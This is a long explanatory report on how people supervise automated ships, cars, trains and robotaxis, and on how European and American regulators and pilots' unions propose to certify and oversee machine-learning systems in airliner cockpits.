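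The Eleventh Circuit upheld the FRA's two-person crew rule by two votes to one on 11 August 2026. It found that the FRA had acted within its powers and reasonably explained its decision, which is a much lower standard than proof that two-person crews are safer. FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA's two-person rail crew rule* reports that the union SMART-TD called the ruling "a major victory for railroad safety". BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, credited the Trump administration with defending a rule written by the Biden administration. The rule remains in force, but in September the railway groups asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Curley's *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule* (2026).

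WTOP News' *Trump administration pushes tougher English rules for Mexican train crews* (2026) describes an FRA proposal that would, among other things, stop crews from using a system similar to cruise control during certification. Engineers would have to show that they can handle a freight train without it, much as airline pilots have to fly by hand in the simulator.

### Ships that went wrong slowly and quickly

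A ship's crew usually have more time to deal with a fault than an aircraft's crew. In open water, they can stop the engines and drift while they work on it. Near a coast, the ship may drift aground, and a large ship can need miles to stop. The extra time also helps only if the crew know that something is wrong.

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. Within about an hour, the cable to its satellite-positioning antenna came loose. The receiver sounded an alarm for about a second and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the ship's heading and speed without accounting for wind and current. After that, only a few small letters on the receiver's display indicated the change.

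The autopilot continued to steer by the estimated position as if it were a satellite fix. It was supposed to warn the crew if that position differed too much from its own dead reckoning, but both now came from the same compass and speed measurements, so they agreed and the autopilot gave no warning.

The officers plotted positions from the same receiver. They had a second navigation system, which used radio signals from land, but they regarded it as a backup, and nobody compared the two. One officer also reported passing a buoy that he had not seen. After 34 hours the ship was about 17 miles off course, and it ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket with more than 1,500 people on board. Nobody was hurt.

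On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore after a sequence of events that lasted about three minutes. The helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust speed at the same time, so the captain ordered another sailor to take over the speed control. While using the bridge's touch screens to transfer it, a sailor accidentally transferred the steering to the other console too. The rudder returned to the centre, the ship began to turn left, and the helmsman reported that he had lost steering.

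The steering still worked, but from a different console. The transfer had also left the controls for the two propellers unlinked. The crew tried to slow down but at first slowed only one propeller, which tightened the turn, and ten sailors died in the accident.

The NTSB found that the Navy had given the crew too little training and inadequate procedures, and it criticised the design of the screens. The ship was in a mode that let one console take control from another without the agreement of the operator losing it. Airline pilots' spoken handovers are meant to prevent this confusion about who has control. The Navy later decided to go back to physical throttles. The bridge already had plenty of people, so the case supports controls that show who is in charge rather than larger crews.

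Merchant ships already use an arrangement similar to extended minimum-crew operations. One officer may keep watch while the others sleep. If the officer does not reset an alarm every few minutes, it sounds on the bridge, and if the officer still does not respond, it wakes a colleague. In 2004 the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch reviewed ten years of accidents and found that a third of the groundings involved a tired officer alone on the bridge at night.

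Most of those accidents happened before such alarms became compulsory, and many of the ships had very small crews who worked long hours. The accidents still support the airline unions' concern about leaving one tired person alone with little to do. A colleague woken by a ship's alarm often has several minutes to reach the bridge, while a pilot might have much less time to reach the cockpit.

### The code for autonomous ships

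The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships in May 2026. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) says the code took effect on 1 July and is voluntary. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) says the code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. Member states will gain experience with it before the IMO adopts a compulsory version. The IMO expects to adopt that version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

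Under the text in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), every ship should have a human master who is responsible for it and can intervene, though the master may be ashore. Crew members and remote operators should be able to supervise the system, understand its outputs and override it. They should also "always be able and prepared" to take over automated functions, and have "ample time" and enough information to do so.

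Pilots' unions ask for much the same in cockpits. The code doesn't specify how much time is ample. On the *Royal Majesty*, 34 hours was not enough because nobody was looking for an error, but the *McCain*'s crew might have recovered in one minute with a well-designed console. The code also relies on operators staying ready, but its main principles don't explain how someone who seldom takes over will keep the skill and attention to do it.

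Under the code, a ship that leaves the conditions it was designed for should enter a "fallback state", a planned condition in which it avoids harm until normal operation resumes. An airliner has no equivalent state. Depending on the ship and the place, the fallback might be holding position or anchoring. Designers may have to provide more than one independent fallback, and should consider events that affect several systems at once.

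This also makes a hijacked data link easier to deal with. If someone breaks into the remote control centre, the ship should be able to cut the link and enter a fallback state until a secure centre, or someone on board, takes control. An airliner that cut its link to a ground pilot would still have to be flown and landed.

One centre may run several ships, but each ship needs its own document setting the minimum staff. Regulators who approved a centre for one ship may have to review that approval when the centre adds a second. This is sensible, because an operator who has time to handle an emergency on one ship might not have time to handle emergencies on two.

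### Cars that rely on a watchful driver

A car can stop within seconds, so software that recognises a danger can respond simply by stopping. If the software misses the danger, a supervising driver may have only seconds to notice and act.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with automated driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph. Hard braking would have stopped it in about 30 metres.

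The software kept changing its classification of her, between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she was crossing the car's path. About 1.2 seconds before the impact, it determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed it to wait a second before acting, to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving.

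The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to be the backup, but she had been looking down at a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had supervised its operators badly and had done too little about automation complacency, which laboratory experiments had demonstrated 25 years earlier.

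About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the staff in each test car from two to one. The second person had mainly recorded data, so it is uncertain whether a colleague would have seen Herzberg in time. But a colleague would probably have noticed an operator watching television. Uber put two people back in its cars when it resumed testing.

Ordinary drivers now have a similar job in cars with partial automation, which steer and control speed but need constant supervision. In 2018 a Tesla drove into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver, who had a game running on his phone. The car checked his attention by sensing force on the steering wheel. In its 2020 report, the NTSB concluded that this was a poor way to tell whether a driver is watching the road, and asked for better monitoring.

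Newer systems track the driver's eyes with a camera, but this has not solved the problem. In early 2024 two Ford cars using BlueCruise, a hands-free system, hit stationary vehicles on highways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. The NTSB investigated both crashes. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, found that the system was designed not to respond to stationary objects at 62 mph or more, to prevent false alarms. Drivers had to respond to these objects themselves, and many probably did not know it.

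In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, tested 14 partial automation systems for how well they keep drivers attentive. It rated 11 of them poor and only one acceptable. It also found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents more crashes than automatic emergency braking and similar features do alone.

Drivers need more time to take over from automation than many emergencies allow. In a simulator study published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked drivers to take back control when nothing urgent was happening, which took them between about 2 and 26 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 60 metres in 2 seconds and 800 metres in 26. People respond faster in an emergency, but they may grab the wheel before they understand the situation.

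A UN regulation on automated lane keeping lets drivers stop supervising under certain conditions. The car must normally give them at least ten seconds to respond before it brings itself to a stop. This is workable because the car can stop even if the driver never responds.

### Taxis with no driver

The best evidence against the pilots' general argument, that safe automation requires a skilled human on board, comes from driverless taxis. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs them in several American cities, and they appear to crash much less than other cars.

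In 2025, Waymo's researchers published a study of 56.7 million miles driven by the company's cars. They estimated that the cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads in the same cities, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The company's later figures, for 127 million miles up to September 2025, were similar.

A study with the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims instead of crash reports. Waymo had two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected from Swiss Re's data on human drivers. Waymo's cars are newer than average, which might explain some of the difference, but they still had about 90 percent fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models with driver-assistance features.

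Waymo took part in all of these studies, so outsiders have reason to check them. They can do so to some extent, because companies have to report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, which publishes the reports. Critics concentrate on what the comparisons measure:

- Human drivers do not report every minor crash, so researchers have to estimate the missing ones, and the answer depends on the estimate. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who has advised NHTSA, found in earlier data that robotaxis had more non-fatal crashes per mile than human drivers.
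- The studies mostly cover city streets in places Waymo chose, with little snow and few motorway miles.
- Crash counts leave out dangerous behaviour that happened to hurt nobody. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses.
- Deaths are too rare to compare yet. At the average American rate of about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused between one and two deaths in 127 million miles.

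The last objection is hard to answer with present data. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was no worse than human drivers. For injuries, however, the difference is so large that errors in the benchmark are unlikely to explain all of it.

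Driverless taxis still depend on people. When a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation, it can request help from remote staff, who look through its cameras and answer a question or suggest a path. They do not steer, and the car can reject the suggestion. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 of these assistants were on duty at a time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. One person can cover that many cars only because a car that needs help can usually wait for it.

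The arrangement can fail when many cars need help at the same time. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some first sent requests for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that they overloaded the backup shared by the whole fleet. Answers came late, and cars stood still and blocked traffic.

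Pulling over to stop can also be the wrong response. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and then tried to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. Almost any human driver who knew someone was under the car would not have moved it. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

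### Which parts of the pilots' argument carry over

The pilots' demand for clear information and usable controls applies to any vehicle that relies on a person to step in. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* could have stopped the ship, but they did not know they had a reason to. The demand applies less to a driverless taxi, whose passengers have no part in driving it, though its remote staff still need to understand the car's requests.

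The argument about skill applies only where a person is expected to drive or take over. A railway that expects engineers to drive without automation should test whether they can, and a carmaker that expects drivers to take over should allow for how slowly they do it. Waymo avoided the problem by automating all of the driving. On roads, removing the human supervisor may be safer than keeping one who has little to do, which contradicts the view that automation always needs a skilled operator on board.

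The case for having a second person as a check is stronger when the operator's decisions are more varied. A train driver mainly decides how fast to go along a fixed track, so a computer can check most of the dangerous choices against a known limit. There is no such limit for a pilot choosing where to take a damaged aircraft. Positive train control can therefore take over more of the checking from a conductor than any current system can from the pilot monitoring.

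Aircraft need a second person who can take over mainly because they cannot stop in flight. A train whose driver is unconscious can brake, and a driverless car whose computer cannot interpret a situation can usually pull over somewhere quiet. An airliner needs a person or an automatic system to fly it to a runway and land it. Regulators allow some twin-engine airliners to fly routes more than five hours' single-engine flying time from the nearest suitable airport, so an automatic backup might have to work for that long, possibly with the damage that caused the emergency.

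Airliners also have to meet a much stricter standard. Assuming an average speed of 30 mph, the American road death rate is about one per 2.6 million hours of driving. Driverless cars that cut this rate by 90 percent would save many lives, but there would still be one death per 26 million hours. That is nearly 40 times the rate of one per billion hours that regulators allow for a single catastrophic failure in an airliner. The two figures measure different things, but they show why a machine that is far better than the average driver may not be good enough to replace a second airline pilot.

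## Machine learning in the cockpit and the rules proposed for it

Driverless taxis use machine learning to recognise pedestrians and traffic lights. Engineers train the software on examples instead of writing a rule for every case. Airliner automation mostly uses an older method, in which engineers decide how the autopilot should behave in each mode and programmers write code that does exactly that.

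Manufacturers and airlines are now trying out machine-learning software, in the cockpit and elsewhere. At a conference in August 2025, Boeing described an automatic taxiing system and the Lufthansa Group described a troubleshooting assistant based on a large language model (EASA, 2025). Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the finalists in an EASA competition a year later included FOR-DEC AI, which would help crews organise information and compare options before a decision.

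### Why learned software is hard to certify

A system that finds the runway with a camera could let an aircraft land automatically at an airport without radio beams. A neural network, a program that passes the image through layers of simple calculations, estimates where the runway's corners are. The system then uses ordinary geometry to calculate the aircraft's position from the corners and the runway's known size. Engineers train the network on images in which people have marked the corners. An algorithm adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's estimates are close to the marks.

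In 2020, Airbus finished testing an A350 that taxied, took off and landed automatically with the help of image recognition. The programme took more than 500 flights. About 450 of them only collected video for the algorithms, and six, with five take-offs and landings each, tested the automatic flying.

With conventional software, engineers can trace every requirement to the lines of code that meet it, and every line back to a requirement. They can't do this with a neural network's weights, because no particular weight handles, say, a wet runway. Engineers also normally check that their tests have run every branch of the code, but this check loses its value with a neural network, because almost any image runs the same calculations. A few tests can cover all the code and still reveal very little about which images the network gets wrong.

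Even writing the requirement for a learned system is hard, because nobody can define a runway as a pattern of pixels the way an engineer can specify what an autothrottle should do at 137 knots. The training images serve as part of the specification, so if they include few snow-covered runways, the specification has a gap that is easy to miss. EASA (2026) made a similar point in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, and added that learned systems may be sensitive to changes in their surroundings, in the quality of their data and in the model itself.

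EASA wants the manufacturer to declare an operational design domain, meaning the conditions the system is designed for. For the runway detector, these might be daylight, visibility above five kilometres and runways of a certain width. EASA also wants evidence that the domain has no safety gaps. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) suggests dividing the domain into small boxes and checking the data and the model in each one.

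The number of boxes grows very quickly. Suppose the detector's accuracy depends on eight conditions: visibility, cloud, the sun's height and direction, the runway's width and slope, how wet it is and how bright its lights are. Dividing each condition into ten ranges gives

10⁸ = 100 million boxes.

An airline with 1,000 landings a day would need about 270 years to fill all the boxes, even if every landing fell into a new one. Engineers can use coarser ranges for conditions that matter less, and they can fill empty boxes with simulated images. If they use simulated images, they have to show that the network responds to them as it does to real ones.

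Performance can drop sharply outside the domain, but the network still produces corner positions for any image, even one of a motorway. Networks also often assign high confidence to wrong answers about unfamiliar images. The aircraft therefore needs a separate way to detect that it has left the domain. A second network trained on the same images would be a poor check, because both could make the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did. Satellite navigation would be a better check, because snow on the runway does not affect it.

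Engineers can get stronger evidence about small networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues examined a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, whose networks each took only a few numbers as input, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. They used a program to prove that some unwanted outputs could not occur anywhere in a given range of inputs, and to find inputs for which the networks broke other rules. Engineers can't easily do the same for a runway detector, because it takes in a vast number of pixel values and there is no exact definition of a correct answer.

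*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) examines another approach, adding a safety net to the network. The safety net is typically simpler software that takes over when the network's output looks unsafe. This is practical if conventional software can already do the job safely but less efficiently. It is harder when an aircraft uses a camera to land at an airport without radio beams, because the network may be doing something no conventional system on board can do.

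### EASA's levels of authority

EASA classifies machine-learning systems by how much authority people give them. The four levels in the table follow EASA, and the subdivisions come from mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the agency's latest guidance. The cockpit examples are illustrative.

| Level | What the software does | Cockpit example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Summarises engine vibration for later study |
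| 1A | Improves what the pilots can perceive | Marks the runway on a camera image |
| 1B | Helps the pilots choose | Ranks airports for a diversion |
| 2A, cooperation | Decides and acts to reach the pilots' goal, under their supervision | Plans and flies the route to the airport the pilots chose |
| 2B, collaboration | Shares a goal and the work with the pilots, who can still override it | Works out the diversion with the crew and takes on tasks as they get busier |
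| 3A | Decides and acts alone, while a person at a distance can step in after an alert | Lands the aircraft after a lone pilot collapses, with an operator on the ground standing by |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | Makes the same landing without a link to the ground |

In 2024, EASA's own examples of AI in the cockpit included visual landing guidance and suggested radio frequencies (AIN, *EASA addresses AI implementation updated concept paper*, 2024).

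EASA divides Level 2, which it calls human–AI teaming, by how the pilots and the software work together. In cooperation, the pilots set a task and the software carries it out. In collaboration, both work towards a common goal, keep a shared picture of the situation and exchange updates as it changes. If the chosen airport closed during a diversion, a cooperating system might keep following its route until the pilots changed it. A collaborating system should alert the crew to the closure, propose another airport and adjust to their reply.

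The boundary will often be unclear, because conventional automation also tells pilots about changes. The distinction matters for safety because collaboration lets tasks pass back and forth between the pilot and the system. Pilots already lose track of which mode is active, and with a collaborating system they could also lose track of who is doing what. Two pilots avoid this by handing over control aloud, and software would need an equally clear way to hand over tasks.

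In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that it considers a system's effect on safety separately from its level when it decides how much evidence to require. It does so because a higher level doesn't necessarily mean a more dangerous system. Level 1 advice to land on a runway that is too short could kill everyone on board, while a Level 2 system that adjusted the cabin temperature would be fairly harmless.

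### What EASA proposes on oversight, explanation and override

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI. Most of them do not apply directly to aircraft, but the Act requires EU lawmakers to take them into account in aviation rules. EASA published its first proposal for doing so, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to Ryan, it sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2).

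EASA presents the proposal as its response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Under the Act, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The Act also requires designers to help those people stay aware of automation bias.

A right to override does little for a pilot who has no time or reason to use it. EASA accepts this, writing that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. Boeing's assumptions about MCAS would have failed that test. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns more generally that people may trust an automated decision system too much because they assume that its human overseer will catch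 every error.

EASA wants explanations to suit the people who use them. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) lists three kinds from the agency's guidance: those for developers, for users during operation, and for governance and maintenance afterwards. A pilot using the runway detector would mainly need to know whether it had found the runway, how reliable the result was and when to ignore it. An engineer would need to know which conditions produced errors. After an accident, investigators would need a record of the images and of what the pilots saw.

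EASA published a proposed third issue of its AI Concept Paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The paper is non-binding guidance for future rules. The new issue adds Level 3 and further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. According to mefby, it also adds large language models but strictly limits how critical their tasks may be.

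Level 3 makes human oversight difficult because the software acts with little or no intervention. mefby describes two solutions. Under remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, a second automatic system, which must be independent of the first, monitors it instead. The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, so it's doubtful that delegated oversight would comply without a person overseeing both systems.

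AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. It would connect the general standards to the existing rules for each part of aviation. The proposal had not appeared by 10 September 2026, when Ryan described it as still to come. EASA had also not yet published its responses to comments on the first proposal, although the comment period had closed in March. A manufacturer of a runway detector can therefore see what evidence EASA is likely to want, but has no final rule to follow.

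### The FAA's approach

The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024. The agency plans to fit AI into the existing certification system step by step, starting with uses where a failure would do less harm, and to draw on technical standards that industry helps write. The roadmap itself does not set requirements for cockpit equipment.

The roadmap separates "learned" AI from "learning" AI. Engineers train a learned system and then freeze it, so every aircraft carries the version that the manufacturer tested. A learning system keeps changing in service, so it might come to behave differently from the version the FAA approved. The runway detector could be either. If it were frozen, the manufacturer could still improve it, but would have to test and release each new version like any other design change.

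The FAA also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because this can obscure the responsibility of the people who design and use it. EASA treats software as a collaborator with a shared goal, which fits poorly with that advice. Even if the agencies differ mostly in vocabulary, a pilot who thinks of the software as a colleague may expect it to notice things that nobody designed it to detect.

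### What the pilots' organisations demand

ECA and IFALPA's *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a position paper of December 2025, takes a firmer line than either regulator. It asks for four things in the cockpit:

- AI should only present options to a pilot, "never a fixed outcome", and the pilot should choose among them and start any action.
- It should show how it selected the options and how confident it is in them.
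- Pilots must be able to override any automation that AI feeds.
- Safety systems on aircraft should not use a "black box", which the paper defines as a system whose inputs, processing and decision-making nobody can understand or trace.

The two organisations also object to regulators' efforts to create trust in AI. They argue that trust should come from certification, training and an accurate understanding of a system's limits, and that pilots should challenge the system's output when necessary. The research on complacency supports this call for calibrated trust. They add that if a pilot and an AI system shared a decision, nobody would know which was responsible for it, and the pilot might choose the option that was easiest to defend instead of the safest.

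Some of ECA and IFALPA's demands protect interests other than safety. They want pilots to give collective consent before anyone trains AI on their flight data, and a legal agreement to compensate pilots for the data's commercial value. Pilots have good reason to fear misuse, since they agreed to the data's collection for safety monitoring. But developers need records of real flights, especially unusual ones, and a dispute over payment could delay a useful safety system.

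### Whether a neural network can meet them

The answer depends mainly on what "understand or trace" means. Engineers can record every input to a frozen network, repeat every calculation and get the same output, so in one sense the network is completely traceable. But the record would consist of millions of multiplications, and it would not explain in human terms why the network identified a taxiway as a runway. If the unions require that kind of explanation, their rule excludes almost every large neural network, however well it performs.

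A less strict reading would require known limits, extensive tests, a warning when the system leaves its domain and a record of what the crew saw. A neural network could meet those conditions. ECA and IFALPA ask for some of them elsewhere in the paper, including the ability to reconstruct what the system showed a person at any time. Pilots don't understand all the internal logic of conventional automation either, and EASA doesn't expect them to. With conventional automation, though, an engineer at the manufacturer can usually find the line of code responsible for an error, which makes it easier to correct the error and show that it won't recur.

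Explanations can also mislead. A language model can give a fluent reason for its advice that doesn't describe how it reached that advice. Pilots choosing a diversion airport might be better served by facts they can check, such as the weather report, the runway length and the calculated stopping distance.

Requiring a system to state its confidence is more practical, and some evidence suggests that it helps. In 2006 McGuirl and Sarter gave 30 instructor pilots a neural-network decision aid that helped them detect and handle ice during simulated approaches. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its confidence level at each moment. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and was more likely to reverse its first response when that response did not work.

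The benefit depends on accurate confidence figures. If the runway detector reports 95 percent confidence, it should be right in about 95 of every 100 such cases. Engineers can test this inside the operational design domain, but outside it the figure may be badly wrong. Pilots would then see high confidence when they should distrust the system.

### Whether a list of options prevents over-reliance

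Pilots who choose from a list still depend on whoever or whatever made it. They may take the first option without checking, or miss a good airport the software left out. In Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, wrong information did harm even when pilots chose the action themselves.

Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues compared two kinds of assistant in a 2024 study of diversions with 32 professional pilots. One recommended airports, and the other supported the pilots continuously while they assessed the situation themselves. Continuous support could help pilots think beyond the system's limits, and they decided faster when it was combined with recommendations. Their comments suggested that they valued quick access to information more than being told where to go. Faster decisions aren't necessarily better, and 32 pilots are too few to measure how often an assistant would cause a rare, serious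 mistake.

Testers should look at unusual cases separately. Suppose, for example, that pilots accept all of an assistant's correct suggestions and half of its wrong ones.

| | Routine diversions | Unusual emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots choose badly without the assistant | 5 in 100 | 10 in 100 |
| The assistant suggests a bad airport | 2 in 100 | 40 in 100 |
| Pilots choose badly with the assistant | 1 in 100 | 20 in 100 |

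Pilots rely on the assistant too much, but it still cuts their mistakes by 80 percent in routine diversions. In unusual emergencies, it doubles them. If only one diversion in 100 is unusual, its average effect still looks excellent. A fair trial would therefore include some cases in which the assistant is wrong, without telling the pilots which, and compare their results with those of pilots who have no assistant.

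Asking pilots for their own choice before showing them the software's might also help, because they would then have an independent answer to compare with it. This takes time and adds work, so it would suit a diversion with an hour of fuel to spare much better than a fire.

Kairós, the company behind FOR-DEC AI, says that "the pilot remains the decision-maker" and that crews should be able to trace the software's reasoning, which is close to what the unions want. This describes who has authority over the decision, but a trial would still be needed to show whether crews notice when the software is wrong.

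### EASA's survey of aviation professionals

Other people in aviation also have doubts about AI, though milder ones. Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, reports EASA's survey of 231 aviation professionals, who rated eight hypothetical uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.4, slightly above the midpoint. EASA called this figure acceptance in its press release, but it averages the ratings for comfort (4.58), acceptance (4.34) and trust (4.28).

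About two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one of the eight uses. Opposition was weaker than this suggests, because each person had eight chances to reject a use. If rejections were independent, the share would reach two-thirds with only 13 percent of respondents rejecting each use. Support for regulation was much clearer, at 80 percent or more for every use the survey asked about.

Respondents gave the lowest ratings to a system that replaced air traffic controllers. They expected to lose their skills without practice and to be unable to recover the situation by hand if the technology failed. This agrees with Bainbridge's argument, but it is a prediction about controllers, not a measurement of pilots' skills. The next lowest ratings went to software that monitors a pilot's body to estimate workload, because respondents worried about their privacy and careers. EASA's plan for a "smart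 cockpit" includes similar monitoring, so pilots may resist equipment that could detect when they are impaired.

The survey is a weak guide to what airline pilots think. EASA sent it to its own AI community and advertised it online, and accepted only people with some connection to AI. About 76 percent of respondents worked directly with AI systems, and 17 percent worked for national regulators. The survey closed in January 2024, so its answers are old for a fast-moving technology. Above all, respondents were judging imaginary systems, so their opinions can show which ones people might resist but not which ones would be safe.

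### When the pilots cannot act

One of the survey's examples was a system that could take over and abandon a landing by itself. Respondents were close to neutral about it, with an average acceptance of 4.27. If such a system used machine learning, it would break the unions' rule that AI may only offer options.

Automatic action can save a pilot who is unable to choose from a list of options. In May 2016, a student pilot in an American F-16 fighter lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft went into a steep dive. Its automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the pilot recovered. The system used terrain data and the predicted flight path and did not need machine learning, but a learned system might one day do the same job better or cover more kinds of emergency.

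ECA and IFALPA do not discuss this conflict. Their demand that pilots be able to override automation fed by AI suggests that they would tolerate some automatic action, but they also want the pilot to start every action. Applied literally, the second demand would prohibit a learned system from doing what conventional automation already does on some Airbus aircraft, such as starting an emergency descent or flying a collision-avoidance manoeuvre. It would also contradict the organisations' own principle that AI should meet the same standards as any other aircraft system.

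A narrow exception would solve most of the problem. The system could warn the crew first, act only if they have not responded by the last safe moment, and let them take back control. The manufacturer would still have to show that the system rarely acts by mistake, because an unnecessary climb or dive can injure people, as on Qantas Flight 72.

Whether to keep the pilot's override is harder to settle. A pilot who has a seizure may push on the controls, and the software could mistake this for a deliberate command. On Germanwings Flight 9525, the pilot at the controls crashed the plane deliberately, and an override would have helped him do so. But an override can also be necessary when the software receives bad data, which happens much more often than deliberate crashes. This favours keeping the override, perhaps requiring a clear and repeated action that a collapsed pilot could not make by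 accident.

EASA's proposed third issue tries to give credit for lives saved. As mefby explains, certification has traditionally considered what happens when a system fails and ignored the harm it prevents. Under the proposal, a system shown to make flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance standard one level lower if a special EASA board agreed. The reduction would not apply where a failure could have the most catastrophic effects. This might exclude an emergency landing system, which has some of the greatest potential to save lives.

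How reliable a learned landing system has to be depends on what it replaces. If both pilots are unconscious and the aircraft would otherwise crash, a system that lands safely nine times out of ten would save most of the people who would have died. That system would be far too unreliable as the planned backup for a lone pilot, because such a backup would need to work about 999 times in 1,000. A learned landing system could therefore be worth adding to a cockpit with two pilots long before it could justify removing one of them.
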